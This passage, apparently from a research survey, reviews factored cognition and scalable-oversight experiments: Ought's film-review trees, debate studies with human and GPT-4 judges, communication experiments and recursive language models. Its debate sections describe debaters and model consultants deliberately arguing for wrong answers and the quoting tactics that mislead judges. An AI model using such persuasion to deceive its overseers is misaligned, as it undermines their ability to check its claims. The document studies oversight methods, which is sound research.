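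The researchers don't name the film, but the phrases match Ignatiy Vishnevetsky's 2013 review of *The East*, a thriller about a woman who infiltrates an anarchist group. Vishnevetsky never gives the members' ages. Two paragraphs before the word "brats", he introduces a team medic, a "den mother" who is an expert hacker, and a charismatic leader. Two paragraphs after it, he describes the medic as a Stanford-trained former aid worker. A person reading the review from start to finish pictures the members as adults without thinking about age, and then takes "kids" as an insult.

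A shrewd rebuttal might have done well within the 200-character limit. The words that introduce the medic's training take fewer than 60 characters, and about 115 more would show that "rich kids" comes from Vishnevetsky's account of a conservative cliché about activists in general. After reading both, a careful judge would probably be much less confident in the claim, though she might still imagine an older medic looking after a group of teenagers. The real claim and quotes may also have been harder to answer than the simplified ones. But the example suggests that it matters a lot who picks the quotes, and that someone who knows exactly which doubt to address can send some evidence that seems too scattered to send.

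Ought attributed three of the nine false positives partly to ambiguous or figurative language. Irony is an extreme form of the same problem, because an ironic sentence quoted out of context seems to mean the opposite of what the critic intended.

### Evidence that is not there

A more common cause was missing evidence that judges failed to notice. It contributed to eight of the nine false positives. In one of them, the root claim was that the reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world despite a ban in China. It had four subclaims:

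- The reviewer emphasizes what the film has to say politically about Chinese history.
- The reviewer emphasizes the film's criticism of Chinese Communism.
- The reviewer describes the politically charged reception.
- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

The subclaims establish that the film makes a political statement and that the reviewer is pleased about the film. Together they seem to prove the root claim, but they don't, because someone can be excited that a political film is spreading for reasons unrelated to its politics. The judges supplied the connection themselves.

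The example fits Roger Ebert's 1994 review of *To Live*, Zhang Yimou's film about one family's life in China from the 1940s to the 1960s. Ebert writes that the film is playing all over the world although the authorities have banned its director from speaking about it. But he values the film for its portrait of ordinary people under terrifying conditions, and he ends by calling the new Chinese films history "being written, celebrated, and mourned".

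According to Ought, the rebutting expert could not point out the flaw directly, because no passage in the review expresses it. A quote can't prove that a statement is missing from a text, since that depends on every sentence. The expert would have had to say "Ebert never says he is glad about the politics" in her own words, which the rules didn't allow. The best available quote may have been Ebert's remark that the director "stands apart from all the political currents". This hints at the right answer, but it is about Zhang, so a judge could accept it and still believe that Ebert welcomed the film's politics.

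The rule also favored the expert who argued for a false claim. She could write subclaims in her own words and phrase them so that they seemed to fit together, while the opposing expert could only quote. In the album-review experiments, both experts could explain themselves, though the malicious expert could also lie.

The same limitation affects the magazine example, because much of what a reader learns from accepted articles is what they leave out. The last paragraph can show an editor's preference for pieces that end without a moral, but no extract can show that she likes pieces whose author never complains. A tree of workers with pointers could establish that an author never complains by searching the whole text, dividing 5,000 characters into 25 parts of 200 and asking 25 helpers whether the author complains in theirs. However, the film judges could not open the review, and such a search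 finds only things that fit inside one part.

In the China case, though, the judge could see without searching the review that none of the four subclaims was about the reviewer being glad of the political statement in particular. She had good reason to find this suspicious, because the expert had read everything, was trying to make the claim look true, and would probably have quoted a sentence to that effect if Ebert had written one. A judge can learn something about the rest of a text from what an informed advocate doesn't quote, provided she notices the gap. The researchers listed the difficulty of individual steps as a cause of eight false positives, and seven of the nine trees had both problems. Much of what went wrong here happened because judges overlooked a gap they could have seen in the subclaims, and a larger allowance of quotes might not have helped.

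### Approval without an approving sentence

Missing evidence mostly led judges to believe false claims, while indirect evidence led them to reject true ones. Ought illustrated this with a paragraph from a review of a film about a woman named Ruth. The paragraph describes the film's subject as the hostility that decent people meet every day, and lists some of what happens to her. She deals with an old racist at the nursing home where she works, and in traffic she sits behind a pickup truck whose driver fills the air with black smoke. At a bar, a man she thought was nice gives away the plot of the book she is reading.

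A reader can tell from the paragraph that the critic likes the film, though no single sentence reveals much about whether it is good. The critic picks details that show how precisely the film depicts small humiliations, and he sides with Ruth. This impression builds over four sentences, so a judge who sees only the one about the truck learns that the film has a truck in it, but not that the critic likes the film.

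The paragraph is about 750 characters, almost four times the allowance. Its first and last sentences each have more than 200 characters, so an expert couldn't quote either in full. She could shorten them, but she would then have to divide the space between the bar scene and the remark that it will break the hearts of regular review readers, which conveys much of the critic's warmth.

This critic says elsewhere in the review that the film is worth seeing, a short phrase that anyone could quote. The paragraph is therefore better evidence about reviews that lack such a phrase than about this one. The researchers also imagined a harder case, in which a film is artistically innovative but the reviewer never uses a word like "innovative" and instead spends two paragraphs describing the scenes that make it so. A few short quotes would mention some odd events on screen. To recognize the events as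 original, a judge would need to see how they work together and know what other films do.

The expert could write "the film is avant-garde" as a subclaim, but the next judge would face the same difficulty, having to decide from 200 characters of quotes whether the subclaim was true.

The weakest-step rule makes this kind of evidence even harder to use. Suppose a review contains ten friendly details, and each multiplies the odds that the critic liked the film by 1.5. A judge who starts at 50% would move to 60% after seeing one detail, and to 98% after seeing all ten if she treats them as independent. If the expert makes each detail a separate argument that the critic liked the film, every step looks weak and the claim fails. The expert can instead write ten modest subclaims that the quotes clearly support, such as that the critic describes Ruth with sympathy. Every lower step then passes,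 but the judge of the root claim has to read all ten subclaims within 400 characters, or 40 characters each. At that length the subclaims are a summary, and the judge has to trust that she would have found the description of Ruth sympathetic too.

Ought counted ambiguous or indirect evidence among the causes of six of the 12 false negatives, more than any other single cause. But it was the sole cause of only one. For the other five, Ought also listed another cause, such as an ambiguous root claim or an overly specific subclaim. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed substantially to eight of the 12. The experiment describes convincingly how the effect of a whole passage can get lost, but it gives a poor estimate of how often this happens.

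### Remedies that nobody tried

To address the false positives, Ought proposed letting experts write rebuttals as claims, each with its own supporting quotes and open to rebuttal in turn. The expert in the activist example could write that the members are adults and quote the medic's training. The opposing expert could answer with "kids", and a judge would compare the two.

This might work well for missing evidence. The expert in the China case could write "None of these subclaims says that the politics is what pleased him", and the judge could check that on her own screen. The expert could also write that no such statement appears anywhere in the review. No quote can prove this to the judge, but if it's false, the other side can refute it by quoting one sentence. If an opponent who has read the review and wants to win doesn't quote such a sentence, the judge has some reason to believe that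 none exists.

It would probably help less with tone. If an expert claims that a review never becomes enthusiastic, the opponent can quote any mildly friendly sentence, and the two will disagree about whether it counts as enthusiasm. The judge then has to decide from one sentence what a reader would decide from the whole review. Rebuttals in an expert's own words can also mislead in more ways than rebuttals made only of quotes, which can mislead only by leaving things out. The weakest-step rule would also have to be extended so that a judge's verdict on a rebuttal affects the step the rebuttal attacks.

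The researchers proposed deeper trees for indirect evidence, expecting them to leave room for discussing such nuances. A larger tree could have separate branches for the critic's choice of details, his attitude to Ruth and his jokes, each with its own quotes. However, every additional step gives judges another chance to reject a true claim. Suppose each claim rests on three others and judges accept a sound step 90% of the time, independently. They would then accept all four steps of a depth-2 tree 66% of the time, and all 13 steps of a depth-3 tree 25% of the time. The researchers hoped that depth-5 trees would eventually handle more kinds of claims than depth-2 trees. A depth-5 tree with three branches throughout has 121 steps, so even judges who are right 99% of the time would accept a sound argument only about 30% of the time. Smaller steps should be easier to judge, which might make up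 for this, but the depth-2 judges already had mostly small steps and disagreed about them a great deal.

They also suggested training judges better, having several people review each root claim before anyone builds a tree, and practising on simpler arguments, such as ones about arithmetic. They had not tried any of these measures and wrote that they couldn't be confident the measures would work.

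### Limits of the experiment and what came after

The report's appendix lists several weaknesses in the study. The same expert wrote both the root claim and the argument for it, and was told to choose claims that depth-2 trees would support best. These experts were Ought employees who knew the experiment's purpose. Because the trees were small, the claims also stayed close to the text. The results may therefore not apply to claims that take several inferences to reach, or to claims that an outsider picks without considering whether short quotes can establish them. Claims about a review's overall effect are likely to be of this kind, so the experiment probably included fewer of them than a random sample would.

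The isolation between workers wasn't perfect either. There were too few participants to give every step of a tree to someone new, so many people judged several steps of the same tree. The researchers scheduled steps to avoid this where possible, and nobody saw both the depth-1 and the depth-2 version of a tree. They also excluded judgments from people who reported that earlier steps had influenced them, but this relies on people knowing what has influenced them. The number of judgments per step varied, and the instructions changed slightly during the experiment.

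These flaws make it hard to draw conclusions about depth or the method's overall accuracy. They matter less for the examples of failure, because anyone can compare the quotes about "brats" with the review and see what the judge was missing.

When Evans posted a link to Ought's report on the forum LessWrong in January 2020, Wei Dai commented that the experiments didn't seem very conclusive and asked whether the report was the final update. Wei Dai could find no sign of the further work the researchers had talked about, and wondered what that implied about AI safety plans that rely on factored cognition. Nobody replied to the comment, but Ought later said the experiments were already over when the report came out. Ought's list of posts contains no later study of the same kind.

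In October 2020 Ought still thought that exceeding human performance would probably take something like factored evaluation or debate, so its decision to stop doesn't show that it had given up on the idea. In the 2022 question-and-answer session, Ought recalled that its findings from the early experiments "seemed brittle and highly dependent on assumptions about the task". Asked who might carry on the research, the team named Sam Bowman at New York University, Alex Gray at OpenAI and Jonathan Uesato at DeepMind.

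## Other experiments in which people must tell what they cannot show

By 2022 Sam Bowman, one of the people Ought named as possible successors, was studying a similar problem with colleagues at New York University. They tried only the core of factored evaluation, two opposing experts and a judge, on many more texts, without building trees. Other researchers have studied a cooperative version, in which one person has seen some examples and honestly tries to describe them to someone who hasn't. None of these researchers was testing factored cognition, but their participants also had to rely on messages about things they couldn't see.

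### Ninety seconds with a long story

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about texts that are mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Fourteen professional writers read the texts and argued for one of two answers to each question, without knowing which was correct. Each argument could have up to 500 characters and came with one to three quotes of up to 250 characters each. The researchers collected 2,944 arguments about 112 texts.

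The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question and saw the story alone, the story with the quotes, or the story with both the quotes and the arguments. As in Ought's Mosaic sessions, that is enough time to read about 360 words, so judges could not read most of the story. With the story alone, they were right 63–70% of the time, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Quotes raised this to 72–74%. With arguments as well, accuracy was 68–72%, so the writers' arguments did not help and may have slightly lowered accuracy.

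Ought never made this comparison between quotes alone and quotes with an explanation. The result may not apply to helpers in a tree, because half of these explanations defended a wrong answer. Nearly a quarter of the judges who answered a survey had stopped using the arguments because they distrusted them. The time limit may also have mattered, since two arguments and five quotes of maximum length would take about 90 seconds to read, leaving no time for the story. But judges typically answered within a minute, and in earlier trials they did no better with two minutes.

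The group next asked writers to rebut each other's arguments and gave judges up to five minutes per judgment. In Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, judges answered correctly about 75% of the time without arguments and 72–73% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

One exchange from this experiment involves missing evidence, which caused much trouble in Ought's film-review experiment. Two writers disagreed about what an alien ship mainly wanted. One claimed that the ship's masters were bounty hunters. The other answered that the ship wanted to bring its passengers unharmed to its masters, and added that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The first writer replied that the bounty hunter claim was "likely" from the context, but quoted no sentence that used the term. Unlike Ought's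 rebutting experts, the second writer could point out an absence directly, and a judge could see that the opponent had not produced the sentence that would have settled the matter.

### Hiding the story completely

A judge who has some access to the story can look for the answer herself and ignore the experts. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) showed judges only the question, two answers and what the debaters wrote. In each round a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotes, and the software marked genuine quotes and displayed them in story order. The judge could ask questions and end the debate when she liked, but lost a few points for every extra round. Twelve of the 19 participants belonged to the university's debating team. For comparison, some judges dealt with a single expert, called a consultant, who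 had twice the space and argued for the wrong answer half the time.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human experts with language models. Each argument had at most 150 words, and after three rounds the judge had read at most 900 words about a story several thousand words long. In the main test, 21 people gave 953 judgments. The models in both experiments are long out of date, but the human judges' results are still the best measurements of how much a short exchange can convey about a hidden text.

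| Experts and judges | No expert | One expert | Two opposing experts | Whole story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people (2023) | not measured | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% |
| People judging GPT-4 (2023) | not measured | 80% | 78% | about 92.5% |
| People judging GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |
| GPT-4-Turbo judging itself (2024) | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

Researchers who want to know whether debate is a good way to supervise AI distrust the first column. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) points out that a judge without an expert also has less information about the text, so comparing against that judge makes any method that supplies some look better. These researchers therefore care more about the difference between one expert and two. But the first column does help show whether knowledge of a text can cross a worker boundary. People who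 knew nothing of the story were right 60% of the time, and people who read 900 words from two opposing experts were right 88% of the time. Even if people who read the whole story were always right, the exchange would have closed 70% of the gap between them and people who knew nothing of it.

The gain probably came from the story's contents, not from the arguing. When Khan and colleagues ran debates in which the judge was the same model as the debaters and had the same information, accuracy on nine of ten question sets fell below that of a model answering alone.

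### Why Pashkov sold the guns

One of the debates that Michael and colleagues printed is about *The Cool War*, a story about a Russian agent called Pashkov. The judge had to decide why Pashkov sells small arms to some Cubans. The honest debater said that Pashkov wants the Cubans as scapegoats for a plan of his own, while the dishonest debater said that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans. The dishonest debater had a strong quote, in which Pashkov tells the Cubans that his side favours any disturbance close to the United States. After the first round, the judge gave the wrong answer a 70% chance of being correct.

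The honest debater then quoted a later scene, in which Pashkov leaves an invoice he has taken from the Cubans on the seat of a stolen car, and another in which an officer reports finding it. The judge had twice asked the dishonest debater to quote the sales conversation in full. The passage, when it was finally quoted, included the moment when Pashkov pockets the invoice. The judge noticed that the honest debater's evidence all came later in the story and ended 99% confident in the right answer. Another judge got the same question wrong with a single dishonest consultant.

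Someone who has read only one scene can't answer this question. But the evidence is three or four sentences that fit together, and a judge who has never read the story still knows what an invoice is and what it means to frame someone. On average, the debaters revealed only 3.5% of a story.

Ought's film judges could see a larger share of each review, up to about 8% at depth 1, and still did much worse than the story judges, so the share of the text can't explain the difference. The story judges saw more in total, about 1,000 characters of quotes per debate, and the debaters could explain their quotes and answer each other. The questions also differed. Ought's experts often made claims about what a critic felt, whereas Pashkov's motive shows in what he does with a piece of paper.

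Longer exchanges alone don't seem to help judges much. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges were as accurate after one round as after two. Khan and colleagues found that extra rounds didn't help model judges, and that human judges did no better when they could ask the debaters questions. The choice of quotes did matter. In 67% of the debates that people misjudged, the honest debater had chosen quotes badly, often missing a sentence that would have settled the question.

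### Questions that quotes could not settle

Khan and colleagues also read every misjudged debate to check whether the question was at fault. They decided that the correct answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotes in 26% of these debates and required large inferences beyond the text in 14%. Since people misjudged only 12% of all debates, these two groups make up about 3% and 2% of the total. Michael and colleagues classified the answer as implicit in 4% of errors, but this was a single debate out of only about 25 errors.

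These low figures partly reflect how the researchers chose the questions. Khan and colleagues kept a question only if everyone who had read the story at leisure gave the same answer and found it unambiguous. A question about whether a reviewer was politely bored would often fail this test. But Michael and colleagues dropped questions that readers could answer from a sentence or two, which should have made the task harder. Neither error analysis has a category for tone.

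The answers to some questions about attitude could be conveyed. In one of the debates from 2024, a model argued that the narrator, Corrigan, has no admiration for Ildwar Gorb. It quoted Corrigan's suspicion that Gorb is a swindler and his curt "Good-by, Mr. Gorb." An alternative version of the argument also included the claim that Corrigan never expresses any admiration. The attitude is easy to convey here because Corrigan voices it. The model said, though, that the quotes come from one encounter, and that a judge would need the other debater to tell her whether Corrigan changes his mind.

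The choice of text can also make a large difference. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people who judged debates about four stories were right 72% of the time about *Our Quarterback Is Missing* and 29% of the time about *The Missing Briefcase*. Michael and colleagues found no clear sign that the story affected the outcome of their debates, but they had filtered their questions heavily.

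Khan and colleagues also tested quotes and explanations separately with language model judges. The judges were most accurate when debaters could only quote and least accurate when they could only argue, because free text gives a debater with the wrong answer more ways to mislead. Together with the results from Parrish and colleagues, this is good evidence that quotes are the safer message when the sender may be dishonest. It is weak evidence about an honest reader of a magazine article, who might convey more in one sentence of her own than in any sentence she could copy.

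Michael and colleagues noted that they had tested debate only where debaters could support their case with a few claims, each backed by a quote. They wrote that knowledge of very complex patterns, or knowledge "induced from many examples", might not allow this, and that people who have such knowledge may not know how to express it. They gave the intuition of experts and a speaker's knowledge of a language as examples, and suggested testing debate on questions of this kind. In the magazine example, an expert who has read all thirty articles may be certain that a draft is wrong for the editor but have no invoice to point to.

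### Judges who lack knowledge instead of a text

Researchers have continued to use hidden stories, for example in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), where the judge again sees only the transcript. But several newer studies show the judge the whole problem and look for problems she doesn't know enough to solve. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Jiang, Chen and colleagues argue that a hidden text is a poor substitute for a real difference in ability. A person who hasn't read a story can still notice that two statements about it contradict each other, but she can't do this with two statements about quantum chemistry if she doesn't understand either.

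In one experiment, weaker models judged ordinary debates between two experts on expert-level exam questions and reached the right answer only 49.2% of the time. When the experts could change their minds and had to look for the exact point on which they disagreed, accuracy rose to 62.1%. This method assumes that the experts are honest, as the helpers in a tree normally are.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had non-experts judge debates on ten technical topics, such as mirror life. Each side had three turns of at most 100 words. By design, about half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, still far below the 88% reached by the judges who lacked only a story.

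The same study also includes a test closer to the problem of the next draft. Some judges read a debate about one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. If the debate had taught them something general, they should have done better on the new question. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which Carro and colleagues describe as a transferable benefit, but the difference is not statistically significant. Judges can apparently get an answer from a debate without learning much they can use on the next case.

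### Describing a puzzle to someone who has not seen it

In a debate, the sender knows the question before choosing what to pass on, but a reader of one magazine article doesn't, because she hasn't seen the draft. The experiment in *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines* (2021) resembles her situation more closely. It used the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a collection of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids with the correct result for each, and the solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. In the experiment, one person, the describer, saw the solved examples and wrote instructions. Another, the builder, received the instructions and the new grid, but not the examples.

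The resulting collection contains successful instructions for 88% of the puzzles, so for most of them, somebody put what the examples taught into words that another person could use. Individual descriptions may have failed more than 12% of the time, because the figure counts puzzles, not attempts. A failure also doesn't prove that the rule couldn't be put into words, since the describer may have misunderstood the puzzle.

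Suppose that in every solved example, the shapes with a hole turn red. The describer can write "Colour every shape with a hole red", and the builder will know what to do. A computer program would first need a definition of a hole, such as a group of background squares from which no path leads to the edge of the grid. The researchers found that the instructions resembled programs but drew on a much wider range of basic concepts. Describers also often wrote things that no machine could execute directly. One might add that the finished grid should look like a staircase, which lets the builder check her work without adding a step to the procedure, much like the tests that Relay players left for their successors.

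The puzzles suit this method unusually well because each has a definite rule, people who solve a puzzle can usually state its rule, and the rules draw on ideas that nearly everyone has, such as counting and symmetry. The magazine editor's taste may not follow a rule, and even if it does, thirty articles may be too few for a reader to find it.

### Showing and telling

A describer who can't find the rule could pass on an example and let the recipient work out the rule. *Show or Tell?* (2020) compared describing with demonstrating in a teaching game with objects of various colours and shapes, some worth more than others. Some teachers could only demonstrate, by choosing objects well while the learner watched, and others could only chat. The study also varied how much of what the teacher saw was visible to the learner.

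Teachers who demonstrated did much the same thing whether or not the learner shared their view. Teachers who chatted used very different language in the two situations. Explanation suffered more than demonstration when the views differed, but when language worked, it conveyed more precise information. According to the researchers, demonstrating is fairly easy for the teacher but leaves the learner to guess the reason for each choice, while explaining is hard for the teacher, who has to guess what the learner doesn't know.

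Summaries and pointers divide the work between sender and recipient in much the same way, and the recipient in a tree is the kind of learner who doesn't share the sender's view.

Many of the chatting teachers who shared a full view with the learner immediately named the most valuable objects, the pink circles, but mentioned only later, if at all, that triangles were worthless. Similarly, a reader asked about the magazine would probably report that the editor likes plain openings before it occurred to her that none of the articles complains about anything. As in the film-review experiment, what is absent tends to be left out of the message, but these teachers were free to mention it and had every reason to help.

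One or two examples rarely settle what the rule is, which makes demonstration weak under a message limit. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) compared the two ways of teaching between artificial agents that had to invent their own signals. Learners taught by demonstration failed when they received little data, and language worked better when teachers were not very competent. Language also worked better on harder tasks, even though the agents started with no shared conventions. Artificial agents may be a poor guide to people. Still, a worker who may read only 400 characters can't receive many examples, so demonstration is hard to use under a tight limit, even though that is when she most needs it.

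### Messages to the next player

In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (2021), Tessler, Madeano and colleagues tested a question very close to the one Stuhlmüller asked in 2018, whether many people with little time each can match one person who keeps working. They used simple but unfamiliar video games. Each player had a limited number of lives and left a written message for the next, who started the game with that advice. For comparison, other people played alone with as many lives as they liked.

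Later players in a chain got further and wasted fewer moves. The chains' progress over the generations looked very similar to that of the lone players. The messages described how the game world behaved, which goals were worth pursuing, what was dangerous and which strategies worked. Players had learned all this from experience, and the knowledge apparently survived being written down and handed on.

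This is much better than the result of Relay. One likely reason is that a Relay player inherited a half-finished program, which she had to understand before she could add to it. A game player started from the beginning and inherited only advice, which she could test at once. If the message warned her about a harmless object, she could touch it, learn that it was harmless, and correct the message for her successor.

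Each player therefore had some experience of her own and didn't depend on messages alone. A message like "watch the green ones" may be nearly useless to someone who has never seen the game but very useful to someone about to play it. The chain shows that writing can direct a newcomer's attention and spare her mistakes, but not that the writing contained everything the earlier players knew. The four kinds of advice also don't include the unstated judgment that the magazine problem requires.

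### Concepts that both sides already have

In all the successful exchanges, the recipient already had the concepts that the message used. "Scapegoat", "hole" and "pink circle" can be short because the recipient learned these concepts through years of earlier experience, and the message only has to pick out the right one. Explaining holes to someone without the concept would take far more than seven words, and drawing a few holes might work better.

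This makes it hard to say how much knowledge a message of a given length can carry. A judge of stories can reconstruct a whole plot from a few hundred words because she has read other stories. Even games with meaningless symbols don't remove this advantage, because according to the study of artificial agents, people who play them quickly develop conventions that map onto concepts they share.

For the magazine, the useful shared concepts would be names for kinds of article. Two experienced editors might have a phrase for a piece in which the writer confesses too much too early, so one could give the other her verdict in five words. Thirty readers picked at random have no such phrase. They could perhaps develop one by discussing several articles together, but isolated workers can't do this. In a tree where workers are constantly replaced, the phrase and its meaning would have to appear in every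 workspace where the phrase might be needed.

The results from Carro and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues are consistent with this, though neither study was designed to test it. Judges did well when they lacked facts about a story but could understand each one on sight. They did considerably worse on technical subjects, where they may also have lacked the experts' concepts. The experiments differ in too many other ways to attribute the whole gap to missing concepts.

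### From one boundary to many

A tree would need such messages to work many times. If a conclusion rests on ten independent verdicts about hidden texts, each right 88% of the time, all ten will be right only 28% of the time. Voting can help considerably. When Khan and colleagues combined the answers of six judges and gave more weight to the confident ones, accuracy rose as high as 98%. At that rate, all ten verdicts would be right 82% of the time. This requires six times as many judges, and voting can't correct a mistake that all six share.

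The experiments also include no one like the workers in the middle of a tree. The debaters had read the whole story, the describers had seen all the solved examples, and the players had played the game. These people resemble the experts in factored evaluation, so the results are some reason for optimism about that method, at least for questions with quotable evidence. In factored generation, someone who receives thirty reports and has to write a thirty-first is describing examples she hasn't seen to a person who hasn't seen them either. Unlike the next player in a chain, she can't check what she has been told unless she opens the articles.

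## Language model systems that pass references instead of full text

A language model can now do the job of the worker in the middle of a tree, who combines reports on texts she hasn't read. In the recipes of Ought's 2022 tutorial, each worker is a call to a language model, and a program decides which call gets which piece of text. Ought places systems like these at the "process-based" end of a spectrum, where people can follow how a task is divided and supervise each step of the reasoning. At the "outcome-based" end, people train the system as a whole and supervise only its final results.

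In a recipe, a programmer decides in advance how to divide the task, whereas the system in *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) lets the model decide as it works. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab designed it to help models handle texts that are too long for them rather than to make reasoning easy to supervise, but it closely resembles Ought's workspaces and pointers.

### A long text behind a variable name

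Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. GPT-5, the OpenAI model in the main tests, had a context window of 272,000 tokens. Models also tend to use a text less well as it gets longer, even when it fits in the window.

A recursive language model keeps the long text out of the context window of the first model, called the root. The system starts a Python session and stores the text in a variable. It gives the root only the text's length, its opening and instructions for accessing its parts. The root writes code, the system runs it, and the root receives a shortened version of the printed output. The code can search the text, split it, or send a piece with a question to another model, whose answer is stored in a new variable. The root keeps writing code until it has put an answer in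 a variable called Final, and the system returns that answer to the user.

For the magazine's thirty articles, the root might write:

```
answers = []
for article in articles:
    answers.append(ask("Is the author the hero? yes or no", article))
print(answers.count("no"))
```

Each pass through the loop gives one article to a fresh helper, and the root sees only the final count. Most parts of the system have a counterpart in Ought's design:

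| Ought's design | Recursive language model |
|---|---|
| Workspace | The root's history: facts about the text, its own code and shortened output |
| Pointer | A variable name |
| Expanding a pointer | Printing part of the variable |
| Sub-question | A call to another model from inside the code |
| Message limit | The cut-off on printed output |
| Reply | The value of Final |

As in Patchwork, the root can pass on an answer it hasn't read. It can also return a reply longer than its own context window by having the code join the helpers' answers.

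The cut-off on printed output limits how many turns fit in the root's context window. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, a window of 272,000 has room for 136 turns. But one turn can start thousands of calls, because the code can make them in a loop. Zhang and colleagues consider this perhaps the most important difference from earlier systems, in which a model could delegate only a few tasks because it had to write out each one. Ought's workers also had to write out each task, which limited how many they could delegate.

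The helpers work under much looser limits than the root. In the standard setting, with one level of calls, a helper is an ordinary model that reads its whole piece of the text. Helpers keep their pieces in variables and write code about them, like the root, only when there are more levels.

### Results on long texts

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on several kinds of question. CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about collections of program files. BrowseComp-Plus has questions whose answers depend on several of 1,000 documents. In OOLONG, the model must sort a long list of entries by meaning and then combine the results, and in OOLONG-Pairs it must list every pair of entries that meets some condition. They used GPT-5 as the root and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the helpers.

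| | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 23,000–4.2 million | 6–11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5 with repeated summaries | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Coding agent, text in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive, no helpers | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive, one level | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
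| Recursive, three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The second row of scores comes from a system that summarizes what it has read whenever its window fills up. Comparing it with the recursive system is the closest test here of summaries against references, but only the first two columns are useful. The OOLONG texts fit into GPT-5's window, so there was probably nothing to summarize, and the summarizing system's scores are close to those of GPT-5 alone. On BrowseComp-Plus, the recursive system scored much higher, at 91.3 against 70.5. However, the researchers used GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, to write the summaries to save money, so poor summaries may explain part of the gap.

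Helpers made little difference on BrowseComp-Plus, where the root could find the relevant documents by searching. On OOLONG, the recursive system without helpers did worse than GPT-5 reading the whole list. Zhang and colleagues found that another model, Qwen3-Coder, had to fall back on keywords when it handled such tasks without helpers. A keyword search for "who" finds many questions about people but misses "Which Norwegian first reached the South Pole?" Sorting entries by meaning requires reading each one, even when the system passes a variable name instead of the text.

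The score on OOLONG-Pairs rose from 0.1 to 76.0, but if the condition depends on what kind of entry each one is, helpers can label the entries separately and the code can pair them. Noticing an unexpected difference between two articles requires someone to read both together, so the higher score may not mean that the system could also compare the thirty articles in all 435 pairs.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how well a model works out how to divide a problem, which Stuhlmüller had expected to be the real difficulty. On LongCoT-mini, a set of long reasoning problems, a recursive version of GPT-5.2 solved 50.6%, compared with 38.7% for the model alone. The recursive version did far better on chess (93.0% against 36.6%) but far worse on mathematics (5.6% against 26.0%). When the researchers added hints about how to divide the problems, its mathematics score rose to 32.0% and its overall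 score to 65.6%. So for some mathematics problems, the system could use a good division but usually failed to find one by itself.

On OOLONG, GPT-5 also chose better divisions and scored higher when its instructions included complete records of other tasks being divided, even unrelated ones. The root read these examples in full.

Later tests found limits to this approach. In *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, each found one fact in a long text 100% of the time unaided, but 85% and 90% of the time with one level of calls. On OOLONG, one level of calls raised DeepSeek's score from 0 to 42.1 but lowered Kimi K2's from 86.6 to 60.0. Adding a second level lowered both OOLONG scores. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) covers a wider range of lengths and finds that recursive models often do worse than the plain model on texts under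 131,000 tokens.

Thirty articles of 2,000 words each come to about 80,000 tokens. One model can read them all together with the draft, and these results suggest that it would often do better than a recursive system. The tested models are now old, and newer ones can probably read even longer texts well without dividing them. So the limit that shaped Ought's sessions hardly applies to the magazine problem any more, though it would apply again with 3,000 articles. But a model that reads everything at once forms its impression of the editor where people can't see it, which Ought had designed its workspaces to prevent.

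### When it helps to hide the rest of the text

Isolating workers can also improve their answers. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks to do nested arithmetic in which only the last digit of each result counts. To work out add(square(double(2)), 1), for example, a network doubles 2 to get 4, squares it to get 16, keeps the 6, and adds 1 to get 7. One network read the full record of the calculation at every step. The other had the same design but read only the current sub-problem and the answers it had received.

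Both networks were almost perfect on calculations up to the longest in their training. On calculations 1.5 to 2 times that length, the isolated network was right 99.6% of the time, and the network given the full record was right 14.2% of the time. On calculations more than five times that length, the isolated network scored 76.4% and the other 9.7%. The researchers attribute the difference to shortcuts. For instance, an inner result may equal the final answer in many training examples, so a network with access to the full record can learn to copy that result instead of calculating. An isolated network has to learn the calculation because it has no access to the earlier result.

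Let x be everything written so far, Π(x) the part that the worker sees, and g the worker's rule for what to do next. An isolated worker always satisfies

```
if Π(x) = Π(y), then g(Π(x)) = g(Π(y))
```

The worker does the same thing whenever her workspace looks the same, whatever is happening elsewhere. Patchwork also relied on this assumption to reuse recorded actions. Yang and colleagues prove that if such a rule is correct on the training examples, it stays correct when the same sub-problem appears inside a different larger problem, provided that the right answer depends only on what the worker can see.

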